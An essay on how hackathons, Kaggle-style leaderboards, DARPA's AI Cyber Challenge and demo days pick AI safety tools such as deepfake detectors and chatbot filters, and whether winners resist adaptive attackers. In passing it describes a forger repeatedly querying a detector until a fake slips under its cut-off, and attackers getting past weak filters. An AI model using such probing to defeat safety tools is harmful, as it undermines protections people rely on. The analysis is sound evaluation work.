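# How short contests and demonstrations shape which AI safety tools get built and funded

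## How hackathons, contests and demonstrations pick a winner

People build many kinds of software to make AI systems safer or online content easier to trust. Deepfake detectors estimate whether a photo, video or voice recording is an AI-made forgery, and AI-text detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text. Content filters block harmful requests to a chatbot or harmful answers from it. Other defences try to prevent users' prompts from making a model break its rules. Security tools search program code for flaws that an intruder could use, and some also write fixes.

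Unlike a spelling checker, each of these tools has opponents with a reason to defeat it. A forger wants the fake to go undetected, and an intruder wants the flaw to stay open.

Many safety and trust tools get their first public evaluation at a short event, from judges, a scoring program or investors. The winners may receive prize money, a research position or funding for a company.

### Four formats

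*Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) classifies these events by how the winner is chosen. In a "competition" a panel of judges decides, and in a "challenge" a scoring formula, set in advance, ranks everyone. Organisers often ignore the distinction, so it is safer to check how an event picks its winner than to rely on its name.

A hackathon is an event of a day or a few days in which small teams build a prototype and present it to judges. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) estimated from 100,356 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that the events last about 36 hours on average and that the average team has three people. Many hackathons are for students, and the judging is quick. MLH's *Judging Plan*, a guide for organisers, recommends that three judges each spend four minutes per project: two on the presentation and demo, one on questions and scoring,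 and one walking to the next table. Each project therefore gets nine minutes of the judges' attention in total before each judge names a top three. The organisers take a second look at the leaders before they announce a result.

The rules in HackerEarth's *The spirit of the competition* exclude code quality from the judging criteria and let judges follow their gut feeling about which project is most impressive. That is reasonable for an event where people come to learn and have fun, but winning under these rules gives little reason to trust a detector.

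Some organisers ask for more than a presentation. Teams at Hawaii's state-run hackathon, HACC, had to reach a minimum technical score before they could give their four-minute presentation in November 2025. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey et al., 2026) sets out the plan for a three-day event in April 2026, at which teams would hand in a short write-up with any code and data. More than 40 judges were to score the entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The prizes totalled only $6,000, but the best teams could also expect invitations to research fellowships. One of the organisers, the AI safety group Apart Research, describes its weekend hackathons as a way to filter for talent, which would mean the judges are choosing people at least as much as tools.

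In a leaderboard contest, all teams work on one problem and a program ranks their entries. Researchers call it a shared task when every team uses the same data and is scored the same way, usually as part of a scientific workshop. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens list three elements of these contests, taken from the "common task framework": public training data, enrolled competitors with the same goal, and automatic scoring on test data the competitors do not have. Most organisers use an outside platform for the scoring, as they did in 317 of the 367 contests that Ustyuzhanin and Carlens report for 2023. Google's Kaggle is the platform with the most users.

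Leaderboard contests usually last weeks or months and draw university groups, company teams and hobbyists. The referee judges entrants by their predictions or code, so nobody needs to give a talk. Winners get a rank, sometimes money, and often a place in a published paper. Two 2026 examples come from NTIRE, an annual workshop on image processing. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants in a contest to spot altered faces in damaged images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest covering AI-generated images of all kinds, which drew 511 registrations and valid final entries from 20 teams.

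A prize challenge is a contest, lasting weeks to years, in which a sponsor pays for the best solutions to a stated problem. The US defence research agency DARPA ran one for two years, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven teams from universities and security companies reached the final, and the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. As DARPA had set out beforehand, the teams had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round. In the scored round, the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws, and an algorithm awarded points, giving particular weight to quick repairs. The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody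 had planted, a kind of evidence that few contests produce.

In demonstration-based funding, funders award grants, contracts or investment largely on the basis of a pitch or a live prototype demonstration. Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies, planned to take five to ten teams from January to April 2026, give them capital at the start and help them find customers and further investors. The programme for the Seldon Lab demo day, on the afternoon of 16 April in San Francisco, listed start-up pitches, an interview and a panel debate, but no technical test, though investors can run one later. The sums are much larger than at a hackathon. Companies from the first batch raised more than $10 million between them, though that total does not measure how much a good pitch helped.

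Real events mix these formats. Google announced in *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge* that it was opening Kaggle to judged hackathons with prize pools of up to $10,000. The 2019–2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge combined a Kaggle leaderboard with a large prize fund.

### An invented contest

To see how the scoring works, suppose a picture agency wants to catch faked portraits. It collects 10,000 portraits, half genuine and half from a single image generator, and shuffles them. It publishes 8,000 of them, each labeled real or fake, as training data that teams use to build their detectors.

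The other 2,000 pictures are the test data, which the agency publishes without the labels. Each team submits a number between 0 and 1 for every picture, and a higher number means "more likely fake". The agency's server marks all 2,000 answers but shows teams their result on only 600, the public test set. The ranking on those 600 is the public leaderboard. The result on the remaining 1,400, the private test set, decides the winner and stays secret until the contest closes. No team knows which pictures belong to which set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes this as Kaggle's standard design.

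The agency scores entries by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine picture. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three genuine pictures score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

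Three teams finish as follows:

| Team | Public AUC | Private AUC | Public rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 | 3 |
| Birch | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2 | 1 |
| Cedar | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3 | 2 |

Ash sent in 200 versions of its detector and kept the one with the best public score. Some of those versions scored well on the 600 public pictures only by luck, which did not carry over to the final scoring. The change in ranks between the two leaderboards is called the shakeup. Kaggle limits how far entrants can hedge against it. They must usually choose just two of their solutions for the final scoring, according to a handbook from the publisher Packt.

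Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences can reorder them. A shakeup therefore does not prove that anyone tuned a tool to the public test.

In the NTIRE deepfake contest, the team AntInternational led the public test with an AUC of 0.9234 but came third on the private test with 0.8691. ShallowReal fell only from 0.9218 to 0.9168 and won. Hopf and colleagues did not suspect teams of tuning their entries to the public test, because they saw no major shifts in ranking between the two test sets. They had also made tuning harder by releasing the public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowing each team one submission, though they accepted that these measures alone could not rule it out. A better explanation for the lower scores is that the private set contained an extra method of faking faces and two extra kinds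 of image damage. All seven teams that took the private test did worse on it.

Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data a tool was built or tested on and the data it is later used on. The picture agency's private set had none, because all 10,000 portraits came from the same pile. Birch's 0.94 is therefore a good estimate of how its detector would do on more portraits from that pile. It is weak evidence of how the detector would do on next year's portraits, which will come from a newer generator and may have been compressed by a messaging app.

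When the agency installs Birch's detector, someone has to choose the score above which the agency will treat a picture as fake. The leaderboard didn't require this choice because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that at the chosen cut-off the detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine portraits, which is its false positive rate.

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of items that are fake. In the contest, half were. Out of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine portraits, the detector would flag 900 fakes and 50 genuine portraits, so about 95% of its alarms would be right. At the agency, perhaps one portrait in a hundred is fake. Out of 10,000 portraits, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. **Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, would be right.** The detector hasn't changed,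 and neither has its AUC, because AUC is based on comparing one fake with one genuine portrait, regardless of how many there are of each.

Contest organisers still have sound reasons for using AUC. Gushchin and colleagues preferred it because it let them avoid imposing a cut-off on every team. That is fair if the aim is to compare research methods, but anyone who buys a detector has to choose a cut-off.

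### Three questions about a winning tool

It is tempting to hear that a detector "won" and conclude that it works. But that could mean at least three things.

**Does the tool work on the test?** A leaderboard with a private test set is a good way to find out. The test is normally static, meaning that its cases are fixed before the tool is seen and do not react to it. Everyone faces the same cases, and a program can score thousands of entries cheaply. Even so, an entry can score well for reasons unrelated to the task. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a defence of contests by current and former Kaggle staff, describes a contest in which entrants had to find artificial "alien" signals in radio recordings. The organisers' software had stored the artificial signals at a different numerical precision from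 the background, and that tiny difference was enough to tell them apart.

The test is even looser at a hackathon or demo day because the team usually picks the examples it shows. We can call both kinds of success "demoability", meaning how well a tool's value comes across in a short, prepared presentation or on a fixed test.

**Does it work on new material?** Sculley and colleagues explain that a score on held-back data predicts later performance reasonably well when future data come from the same source as the training data, but that in deployment they often don't. Organisers can partly address this by testing on material from other sources. Gushchin and colleagues kept most of the best open image generators, and the commercial ones, out of the training data and saved them for the later test sets. A 2025 deepfake contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had entrants train on one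 collection of faces and tested them on another, drawn from real-world deepfake incidents. A good score on such a test is better evidence that a tool will work on new material than a good score on a random split, but the test still covers only the fakes that existed when the organisers gathered their data.

**Does the tool work against someone trying to beat it?** Robustness under adversaries is how well a tool keeps working when people study it and change their behaviour to defeat it. The main concern is an adaptive attacker, who chooses an attack after learning how the defence works or how it responds. For example, a forger with access to Birch's detector could submit a fake, check the score, alter the picture slightly and try again until the score falls below the cut-off. Ash used the public leaderboard in much the same way. A method that works once may work on thousands of other fakes,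 but the 0.94 on record would not change.

The NTIRE organisers knew about this danger. Hopf and colleagues warn of forgers who deliberately damage an image to exploit a detector's weaknesses. Gushchin and colleagues used their own detectors to learn which distortions did the most harm, and they included attacks designed to erase watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI images. This made the test harder, but the attacks were not aimed at any particular entrant's detector. Instead, one team, TeleAI-TeleGuard, adapted to the test by inspecting the validation images, a practice set, and adding three more kinds of distortion to its training. The flaws that DARPA's organisers planted also did not change in response to the systems searching for them.

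A sponsor who wants to know about adaptive attackers can hire a red team to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Red teaming takes time and skill that a weekend event may not have, and it sometimes carries risks. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that, as one safeguard against misuse, the organisers ruled out tracks that would have stress-tested biosafety measures directly.

A tool could do well on all three counts. Perhaps the teams that win on a fixed test are better engineers, and their tools also hold up longer against forgers and intruders. Or perhaps polishing a demo or raising AUC by another hundredth takes effort away from work that no judge will see. A misleading contest does little harm if funders and developers test the winner again before they pay for it or rely on it. Otherwise, teams have good reason to build for the judges. Which of the three questions can we answer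 with a short contest, and does that answer influence what people build and pay for?

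## The case that short contests favour tools that show well

Critics of short contests argue that the events reward tools for the wrong quality. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Judges and scoring programs measure something other than robustness under adversaries.
2. Contests select strongly on what they measure.
3. Teams know this, so they build for the judges and neglect the rest.
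4. Money and attention go to the winners.

The first two premises imply only that a contest's winner may be barely more robust than the other entries, which is a missed chance. The third supports a more serious criticism, that contests make the whole field of tools worse. If the fourth is false, neither problem matters much, because few people will rely on the winner.

Most of the research behind these premises is about other subjects, such as nuclear transport, wages and civic software. It explains how a contest could mislead people about an AI safety tool, but not how often that happens.

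### Displays and experiments

On 17 July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a diesel train at 100 miles per hour into one of its flasks for carrying spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and millions of people saw the crash on television. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything.

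In 1988, the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished experiments from public displays. People run an experiment to find something out, so the result may surprise them, whereas they put on a display to convince an audience of something they already believe.

By this standard the crash was mostly a display. The Central Electricity Generating Board's notice *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984) says the purpose of the crash was "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. The engineers had done their learning in earlier tests. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, by Blythe, Hart and colleagues, describes a programme that began in 1981, included more than a hundred tests on flask parts, scale models and other pieces, and ended with the crash. IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 millions of people tuned in* concludes that the crash taught little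 that more conventional tests could not have.

So viewers could not see the serious testing behind the display. A company that had done no testing could have staged the same crash and, with luck, got the same pictures.

The board also chose the speed and angle of the crash, and a saboteur might have chosen a different worst case. According to *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007), the crash left viewers with a lasting impression of what a "worst case" looks like.

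In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong to people who are further from it. This is another reason to distrust an audience's impressions, including those of a hackathon judge who has only four minutes per project.

Technology demonstrations have the same limits. In a chapter of *Tech*, edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), the sociologist Claude Rosental describes an investment summit held in Jerusalem in 2020, with more than 23,000 registered participants. In a session billed as "No Pitches, just Wow", the head of a start-up presented a Wi-Fi box that doubles as a radar and can detect when an elderly person falls. An actor playing an 80-year-old man walked to a sofa, sat down, stood up and fell. Screens showed a red dot following him, then an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance.

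The demo took just over three minutes. Rosental notes that it showed a "drastically limited selection" of the product's features and followed the industry's usual practice. An investor cannot tell from one scripted fall how many real falls the box would miss, or how often it would call an ambulance for somebody who had dropped onto the sofa.

Some demonstrators simulate functions that do not exist yet, or rehearse the one path through the software that works. This need not be deceitful if everyone understands what a demo is for. In *Demo or Die* (1996), Wagner and Capucciati, two designers at the software company SunSoft, openly described the demo they had built as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product".

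A leaderboard contest is much closer to an experiment, because the entrants do not choose the test cases and the result can show that their tools work poorly. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, even the winning detector classified only 65% of the hidden videos correctly. But critics can still apply their first premise to leaderboards, because a score is usually an average over typical cases, while an attacker looks for the case the tool handles worst.

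Suppose two detectors face a test with 20 equally common kinds of forgery. Detector A catches 99% of the fakes of 19 kinds but only 5% of the twentieth, so it catches 94.3% overall. Detector B catches 88% of every kind. If false alarms are equal, A wins easily. Then forgers discover the twentieth kind and stop using the others. **A now catches 5% of their fakes, and B still catches 88%.**

A tool's average score is close to what users care about when the tool has no opponents. Tumours, for example, do not change shape in response to a new scanner. But when there are opponents, a single weakness can determine how well a tool performs, even if it barely affects the average score.

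This shows that a contest score and robustness are different things, but they may still be related, which leaves the critics' argument open to challenge. A team that understands its problem well may do better on both. Staged demonstrations can also go wrong. Eckel and colleagues recall that at Tesla's 2019 presentation of its Cybertruck, a metal ball broke the supposedly bullet-proof glass. Useless tools presumably fail on stage more often than good ones, so a successful demo is at least weak evidence in a tool's favour.

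To settle the question, someone would have to take all the entries in a contest, including the losers, and give each to a red team with the same budget. The correlation between contest scores and red-team results would show how well the scores predict resistance to attack. Testing only the winners would not be enough, because even if the red team broke every winner within a day, it might have broken the losers within an hour, and the contest would still have picked the stronger tools.

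### The arithmetic of picking a winner

How much would a given correlation matter? A simple model gives a rough answer.

Suppose each entry has a demo score and a level of robustness, both measured in standard deviations from the average entry, so an entry at +1 is better than about 84% of the field. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line. The correlation, r, measures the strength and direction of that relationship. It is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if entries that show better tend to be less robust.

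Under these assumptions, an entry with demo score d has an expected robustness of r × d. The winner is the entry with the highest demo score, so:

expected robustness of the winner = r × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

where N is the number of entries. For 100 entries the expected maximum is about 2.51. If r is 0.3, the winner's expected robustness is therefore 0.3 × 2.51, or about 0.75. If r is 0.8, it is about 2.0. The most robust entry sits near 2.5, because robustness is also a set of 100 draws from a bell curve.

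The table gives the winner's expected robustness for contests of different sizes.

| Correlation r | 10 entries | 100 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Even with a weak positive correlation, a contest still does better than picking an entry at random, which gives an expected robustness of 0. At r = 0.3, the winner of a 100-entry contest has an expected robustness higher than that of about 77% of the entries.

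The critics can point out that this gain is small. A sponsor could ignore the demos, pick three of the 100 entries at random, test only those for robustness and keep the best. Its expected robustness would be about 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the contest winner. At r = 0.3, the winner would also be less robust than the average entry about one time in five.

Bigger contests do not solve the problem, because they attract much better tools but the sponsor mostly fails to pick them. At r = 0.3, going from 10 entries to 1,000 raises the expected robustness of the most robust entry by 1.7, but raises the winner's by only about 0.5.

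If r is negative, the contest is worse than picking a winner by lottery, and the more entries it attracts, the worse the winner is likely to be. Some features that help a tool in a demonstration would push r down. A chatbot filter with a lenient setting is less likely to block an innocent question on stage, but it also lets more attacks through. A detector that displays an exact score for every picture makes a livelier demo than one that answers only "real" or "fake", but the score gives forgers much better feedback.

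The arithmetic depends on the second premise, that selection is strong, but real contests probably select less strongly than the model suggests, partly because judges' scores are noisy. If half the variation in the scores is chance, a correlation of 0.3 between robustness and the true quality of the demo becomes a correlation of about 0.21 between robustness and the scores, and the winner of a 100-entry contest has an expected robustness of only 0.53. Because noise makes the choice of winner more random, it lowers the winner's expected robustness if r is positive and raises it if r is negative.

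Organisers may also have fewer serious entries than they advertise. The NTIRE contest on AI-generated images had 511 registrations but only 20 valid final entries. The expected maximum would be about 3.0 for 511 entries, but it is only about 1.9 for 20.

The bell curves are also an assumption, and they may not hold among the best entries, where the contest has to pick a winner. Part of the correlation between score and robustness in a real contest probably comes from the difference between tools that work and tools that are broken. Among the ten best entries, whose scores may differ by a few thousandths of a point, score and robustness could be almost unrelated. The contest would then help to eliminate bad entries but would be nearly useless for choosing among good ones.

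We could check some of this easily. Organisers could have a second panel judge the same projects without seeing the first panel's marks, and the agreement between the two would show how much of the result was luck. They could also publish the number of working entries alongside the number of registrations.

### What teams build when they know the criteria

The first two premises concern how a contest chooses among a fixed set of entries. The third is that contests also change what teams enter.

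The classic economic model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper aims partly to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. If an employer pays a bonus for the parts of a job that are easy to measure, workers may take effort away from the parts that are hard to measure, and a fixed wage avoids this.

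A small example in the spirit of their model shows how the shift happens. Let a be a team's effort on what the judges will see, and b its effort on robustness. The contest pays w for each unit of a. It pays nothing for b, but the team cares about robustness and values each unit at v. Suppose the total cost of effort is:

(a² + b² + 2kab) / 2

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work interact. If k is positive, each makes the other more costly, perhaps because the team has only one weekend. The team does best when the last unit of each kind of effort costs exactly what it brings in, so a + kb = w and b + ka = v. Solving for b gives:

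b = (v − kw) / (1 − k²)

When k is positive, a higher reward for show (w) reduces the team's effort on robustness. Take v = 1 and k = 0.5. With no prize, the team puts one unit of effort into robustness and none into show. With w = 1, it puts about 0.67 units into each. With w = 2, it puts two units into show and none into robustness. The team cares about robustness equally in all three cases, so the premise can hold without anyone being cynical.

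The main objection is that k in the same formula may be negative, in which case the two kinds of work help each other and a bigger prize increases both. With k = −0.5, raising w from 1 to 2 raises the effort on robustness from 2 to about 2.67. In practice, a cleaner training set or a faster way to run tests could easily improve both a detector's leaderboard score and its resistance to attack. The NTIRE team trained on extra distortions to do well on the test, but its detector may well have become better at handling damaged pictures in general.

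So the third premise depends on the sign of k, which probably differs between a weekend and a two-year programme. Evidence from hackathons suggests that when time is very short, work on the demo displaces other work.

*Hackathons and the Making of Entrepreneurial Citizenship* (Irani, 2015) describes a five-day hackathon on "open governance" that Irani joined at a design studio in Delhi. One participant, a legal anthropologist, warned the group that improving the text of laws would achieve little, because mining companies, police officers and others exploited ambiguous laws in local contests for power. He also pointed out that only about 10% of Indians had internet access.

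Most of the group took his side. They settled on a system through which poorer Indians could put pressure on their elected politicians, with help from activist groups. This would have required weeks of building trust with those groups, and probably a telephone service or public kiosks. The group had to drop everything except a website, as one of the engineers explained: "What we implement in five days is probably a website."

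The anthropologist walked out after an argument with the organiser, who later said that when time is short, he avoids choosing participants who see things too differently and might create conflict. That may be sensible if the aim is to finish a demo, but it is a bad way to build a safety tool. Someone has to ask how an opponent would get around the tool, even though such questions make it harder to finish in a five-day sprint.

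On the last morning, the engineers had a page with broken links and a database that did very little. Irani and another designer presented a slide show of their drawings. Two years later, the demo had led to no projects, grants or working software.

This account vividly shows how a deadline can determine what gets built, but it covers only one event, which had nothing to do with security. The participants were volunteers, and Irani mentions no cash prize, so the case is better evidence about time pressure than about the incentives in the economic model. Irani mainly argues that hackathons sometimes produce technology but always train participants to think like entrepreneurs, who prefer quick action to slow negotiation with people unlike themselves. Someone could accept this and still think a hackathon is a good way to find a promising detector.

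An experiment could test the third premise. Organisers could tell a random half of the teams at the start that a red team will attack their prototypes and that the result will count towards the prize. The other half would hear only the usual criteria. At the end, the red team would attack every prototype. If the teams that expected an attack built more robust tools, the usual criteria were leading the others to neglect robustness. If there was no difference, the teams were already making their tools as robust as their time and skill allowed.

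### Whether money follows the demo

The fourth premise is that money and attention go to the winners. According to Rosental, investors at the Jerusalem summit used demos to decide whether to put money into a start-up, and journalists used them to get attractive pictures and enthusiastic stories. Impressive start-ups also made the organising company's own investment funds look good. Few people there had much to gain from showing that a product did not work.

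Rosental has also studied how demonstrators persuade people to support unfinished technology. *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (Rosental, 2019) analyses one demo from MIT's Media Lab and one from a Silicon Valley software firm, and treats both as ways of making promises. This matters for the critics' case because demonstrators can easily promise future robustness, which is hard for an audience to check in a few minutes.

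Public funders can also be an audience. *Shifting in and out of context*, an ethnography of a government-funded team developing automated video surveillance, describes how the researchers used theatrical methods to present their work to the funder as ready for practical use. The performance did more to establish the researchers' credibility as "scientist-entrepreneurs" than to show that the system was useful.

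That finding can also be used to argue against the critics. Funders may know that a demo reveals little about the product, and watch it to judge the team. *Hackathon* (Irani, 2024), a later essay on the Delhi event, supports this reading. Drawing on Wally Smith's work on demos as stories about how people might use a technology, Irani writes that audiences asked "could this work" more than "will this work". They took a demo as proof of the team's abilities at least as much as of the proposed solution. Investors expect a start-up to change its product anyway.

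A prototype can also help people agree on what they want. Suchman, Trigg and Blomberg (2002) describe it in *Working Artefacts* as a way to align the interests of a technology's developers and its future users. A funder who backs a good team with a clear idea of its users' needs has not made a mistake, even if the first version of the tool would fail under attack.

This is a strong reply, but it only works if a team's performance on stage is a good guide to its ability to build robust tools. The selection arithmetic also applies to teams, with r as the correlation between presenting well and being good at security. That correlation may be low. Even then, a misleading demo does little harm if the funder pays for a proper attack on the product before anyone relies on it.

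It is hard to tell from past winners' success whether winning a contest brings in money, since good teams would probably have attracted funding anyway. It is better to compare teams that narrowly won with teams that narrowly lost. When the gap in scores is tiny, luck largely decides who comes first, so the two groups should be about equally good on average. If the narrow winners go on to raise much more money, the prize or the publicity is probably responsible. Researchers would then need to ask the funders whether they had anyone try to break the tool before they paid.

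## The case for contests and the case for redesigning them

Critics judge a contest by the tool that wins it. Many defenders care more that it produces data anyone can use and an honest record of how well the best teams can do the task, and that it attracts people who would not otherwise have worked on the problem. If these benefits last, a winning detector that fails within a year is a modest loss.

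### A cure for "glamor and deceit"

Shared tasks became common partly because they guarded against research that impressed people but didn't work. *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the statistician David Donoho, follows an account by the linguist Mark Liberman in describing how J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs evaluated American research on machine translation in the 1960s. Pierce found the field prone to "glamor and deceit". Researchers were in awe of theories of language and paid too little attention to whether the translations were good. After his evaluation, US work on machine translation nearly stopped for decades.

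Funding came back with a test that researchers could not influence with charm. A team at IBM had a digital copy of Canadian government documents in English and French, so it could check a program's output against a human translation. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the approach and challenged research teams to compete, while NIST, the US standards agency, kept the test data secret and did the scoring. Liberman calls this the common task method. Funders could now ask for a score instead of relying on a good talk, a difference that critics miss when they treat a leaderboard as just another kind of demo.

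As Donoho reports it, Liberman's experience is that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and people reuse the shared data in ways nobody expected. We can write the first of these regularities as:

error after t years = floor + (starting error − floor) × (1 − p)^t

where p is the share of the remaining gap that researchers close each year. With a starting error of 40%, a floor of 5% and p = 0.15, the error after ten years is about 12%. No single contest along the way needs to produce a tool worth using.

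CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that has run since 1994, is the best argument for this kind of patience. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the 2024 Nobel Prize for protein prediction as the first for research driven by benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to compare their models.

But forgers adapt to defeat detectors, whereas proteins do not change to defeat a predictor and nobody wrote the Canadian documents to confuse IBM. If researchers still close 15% of the gap each year, but forgers learn enough to add three percentage points to the error, the error settles at about 25% instead of 5%. At that level, the year's gain (15% of 20 points) cancels the year's loss. The contests are as productive as before, but the field has to keep running them to stop the error from rising.

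### What is left when the winner is forgotten

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, argued for the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020 on the basis of its by-products. He wrote on Facebook's technology site that forgers were exploiting advances in AI research while researchers were neglecting detection, and that the company had paid for an open dataset to change that. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* quotes him as saying that nine months earlier there had been no good detector to download, and that giving everyone a decent starting point probably mattered more at that stage than attacks designed to fool detectors.

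This is a sensible view of what a new field needs first, but it stops applying as the field grows. The NTIRE contests of 2026 drew hundreds of sign-ups, so organisers can no longer say that nobody is working on the problem.

Even a bad result can be a useful by-product of a contest. A company selling a detector would have had little reason to publish a figure like the 65% that the winner of Facebook's contest scored. Sculley and colleagues give a reason to treat a contest's best score as a ceiling. When the Kaggle staff combined contest entries, they got little or no improvement over the top ones, which suggests that the entrants had already extracted nearly everything they could from the data. A poor best score is then evidence that the problem is hard, at least with that data. *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*, in the trade publication Biometric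 Update, found few if any insights that people could act on. A newsroom might learn from the contest that detection is hard, but it would still have to decide what to do with a particular video.

Donoho's later work sets a stricter condition for by-products. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes the speed of progress in machine learning to three practices that work together. Researchers share data, share code that others can rerun, and compete on common challenges. Without the code, entrants learn only who won, not how. Donoho warns that a winning method may be just random tweaks that came first by luck, and that the research community has to examine it before anyone can call it knowledge. By this standard, a contest that publishes its data and its winners' code has a good claim to have helped the field, while a demo day that leaves behind only pitches has almost none.

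Openness is riskier for a deepfake detector than for a translation program. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, describe how detection technology becomes easier to circumvent as it becomes more accessible. The sharing that makes contests productive can also help forgers, who can test fakes against the winner's code as often as necessary. Organisers could publish the data and keep the best detectors private, but they would lose much of what Donoho values.

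Donoho's essay even contains an example that critics could use. Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, went from unfamiliar to near-compulsory over a few meetings with a collaborator. After looking at several competitors, Donoho attributed Seurat's spread to its ease of use and attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Easy sharing helps good tools spread quickly, but it also helps tools that look good in demonstrations.

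The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on different grounds. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the usual complaints, including that researchers game the tests and that results transfer badly to the real world. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts all of them but still thinks benchmarks have worked. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, but in image recognition the ranking of the models mostly does. If that holds for detectors, the picture agency should rely on Birch's ranking above Cedar rather than on its score of 0.94.

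The critics can reply that opponents change the ranking too, as forgers did once they found detector A's weak spot. Hardt's evidence comes from tests in which nobody was looking for weak spots to exploit. Hardt also says the stability does not extend to benchmarks that rank language models by combining many tasks, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders.

### People and start-ups

The organisers of the DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical contests, say another benefit of contests is that they create communities that work across disciplines (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023, in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*).

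Prince and Josh tried a more ambitious version while they were interns at Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people build start-ups. They ran a 12-hour AI security hackathon with the training organisation BlueDot Impact. More than 160 people registered, but the organisers wanted potential founders, so they interviewed the most promising applicants and aimed for no more than about 30 participants. A dozen teams had to build something that would contribute to AI safety and could grow into a business large enough for venture capital. The judges wanted working code rather than polished presentations, though the organisers admit they should have made this clearer.

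Their argument rests on the formula "Impact = magnitude * direction". They say most people in AI safety concentrate on direction, meaning whether their work helps at all. Start-ups add magnitude because they can attract far more money and staff than donors would pay for. If a contest with £2,000 in prizes finds one founder whose company goes on to protect thousands of customers, it hardly matters that the other prototypes were abandoned soon after the event.

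Magnitude also multiplies a negative direction. If a company sells a chatbot filter that attackers can easily get past, and customers trust it enough to drop their own checks, each new customer is less safe than before, and rapid growth increases the harm. Prince and Josh concede that keeping a company's direction positive is "tough". A one-day event can show whether a team builds quickly and has a plausible market, but it leaves little time to test how the product stands up to attack, which is a large part of its direction.

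The organisers also advertised in AI safety group chats and wrote to people who already worked at AI labs or safety organisations, so many of the participants were not new to the field. The event may still have turned some of them into founders, but to know that, we would need to compare what they did next with what similar applicants did after being turned down.

### Changing the rules

Reformers accept much of the critics' case but blame particular contest rules. If teams build for the judges, organisers should be able to get what they want by scoring it. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, treat a contest as a game whose organisers must write effective rules, and recommend writing a detailed proposal that outside reviewers can examine.

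*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) gives an encouraging example from a contest that scored speed as well as accuracy. Some entrants tried to improve both together, but the best entrants reached top accuracy first and then made their programs faster without losing any accuracy. The example fits the critics' third premise, but here the effect helped the organisers.

Keeping some test data hidden already defeats crude tuning. Marot and colleagues describe an entrant who wrote a script to submit slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum allowed. One entry got a lucky score that put the entrant first on the public leaderboard, but the entrant finished seventh on the private one.

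Sculley and colleagues want organisers to go further and test on data that do not yet exist when teams build their entries. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, for AI systems that fix software problems, freezes the entries for three months, then tests them on problems people have reported in the meantime. A deepfake contest could do the same by scoring frozen detectors on fakes that appeared after the deadline.

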